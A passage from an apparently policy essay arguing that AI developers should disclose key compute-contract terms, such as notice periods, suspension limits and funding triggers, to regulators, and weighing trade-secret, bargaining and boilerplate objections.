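5. Does any funding shrink or become more expensive if the developer misses a target for revenue or computing capacity?

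The visible text of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with CoreWeave suggests the first four answers: yes; almost certainly yes; only on a short list of grounds; and no, unless the law requires it. OpenAI would have to supply the fifth, which isn't in the agreement, but the whole statement would fit on half a page.

California could require developers to answer these questions in the framework they must already produce, and New York's new office could collect the answers with each registration. An AI law would work better than a securities rule because it would cover OpenAI before it goes public. A legal duty would also work better than a voluntary promise, because compute contracts often require secrecy from both sides, as CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI does, but usually allow disclosures that the law requires.

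Suppliers would object that contract terms are trade secrets. That is a good reason to omit prices, quantities and chip types, as the statement does. The objection is much weaker for the remaining terms, since Anthropic and SpaceX have already published their notice period, and CoreWeave its limits on suspension, without obvious harm to any of them. Notice periods are the most sensitive of these, because a rival could use them to work out when a large block of machines might become free. Broad ranges, such as "under six months", would hide the exact date but still show whether a developer could lose its machines quickly.

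The effect on bargaining is a more serious problem. If a supplier publicly agreed to suspend fees during a safety pause, its other customers would ask for the same term. Expecting this, the supplier might refuse the first request, and the disclosure rule would make the clause rarer. Developers could also lose, since a supplier that read that Anthropic had accepted harsh terms elsewhere would be less inclined to offer it better ones. It would help if the regulator received the statement immediately but published it a year later, when most of the negotiations it could affect would be over. However, the public would also learn of a dangerous term a year late.

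Lawyers might also reduce the answers to boilerplate. Almost every developer would probably answer yes to the first question, which would tell readers little new. The answers on government orders, suspension and funding would vary more, and a regulator could ask to see the contract clause behind any answer that seemed evasive.

Even complete answers would show what a contract allows but not whether it influenced anyone. To find out, a regulator would need the documents managers used to decide when to restart after a pause. A law could require the developer to hand these over in confidence after any pause longer than a week. But managers who knew a regulator would read the documents might discuss compute bills only in meetings. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, might notice this more easily than an official reading the file months later, if they had access to the company's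 finances as well as its models.
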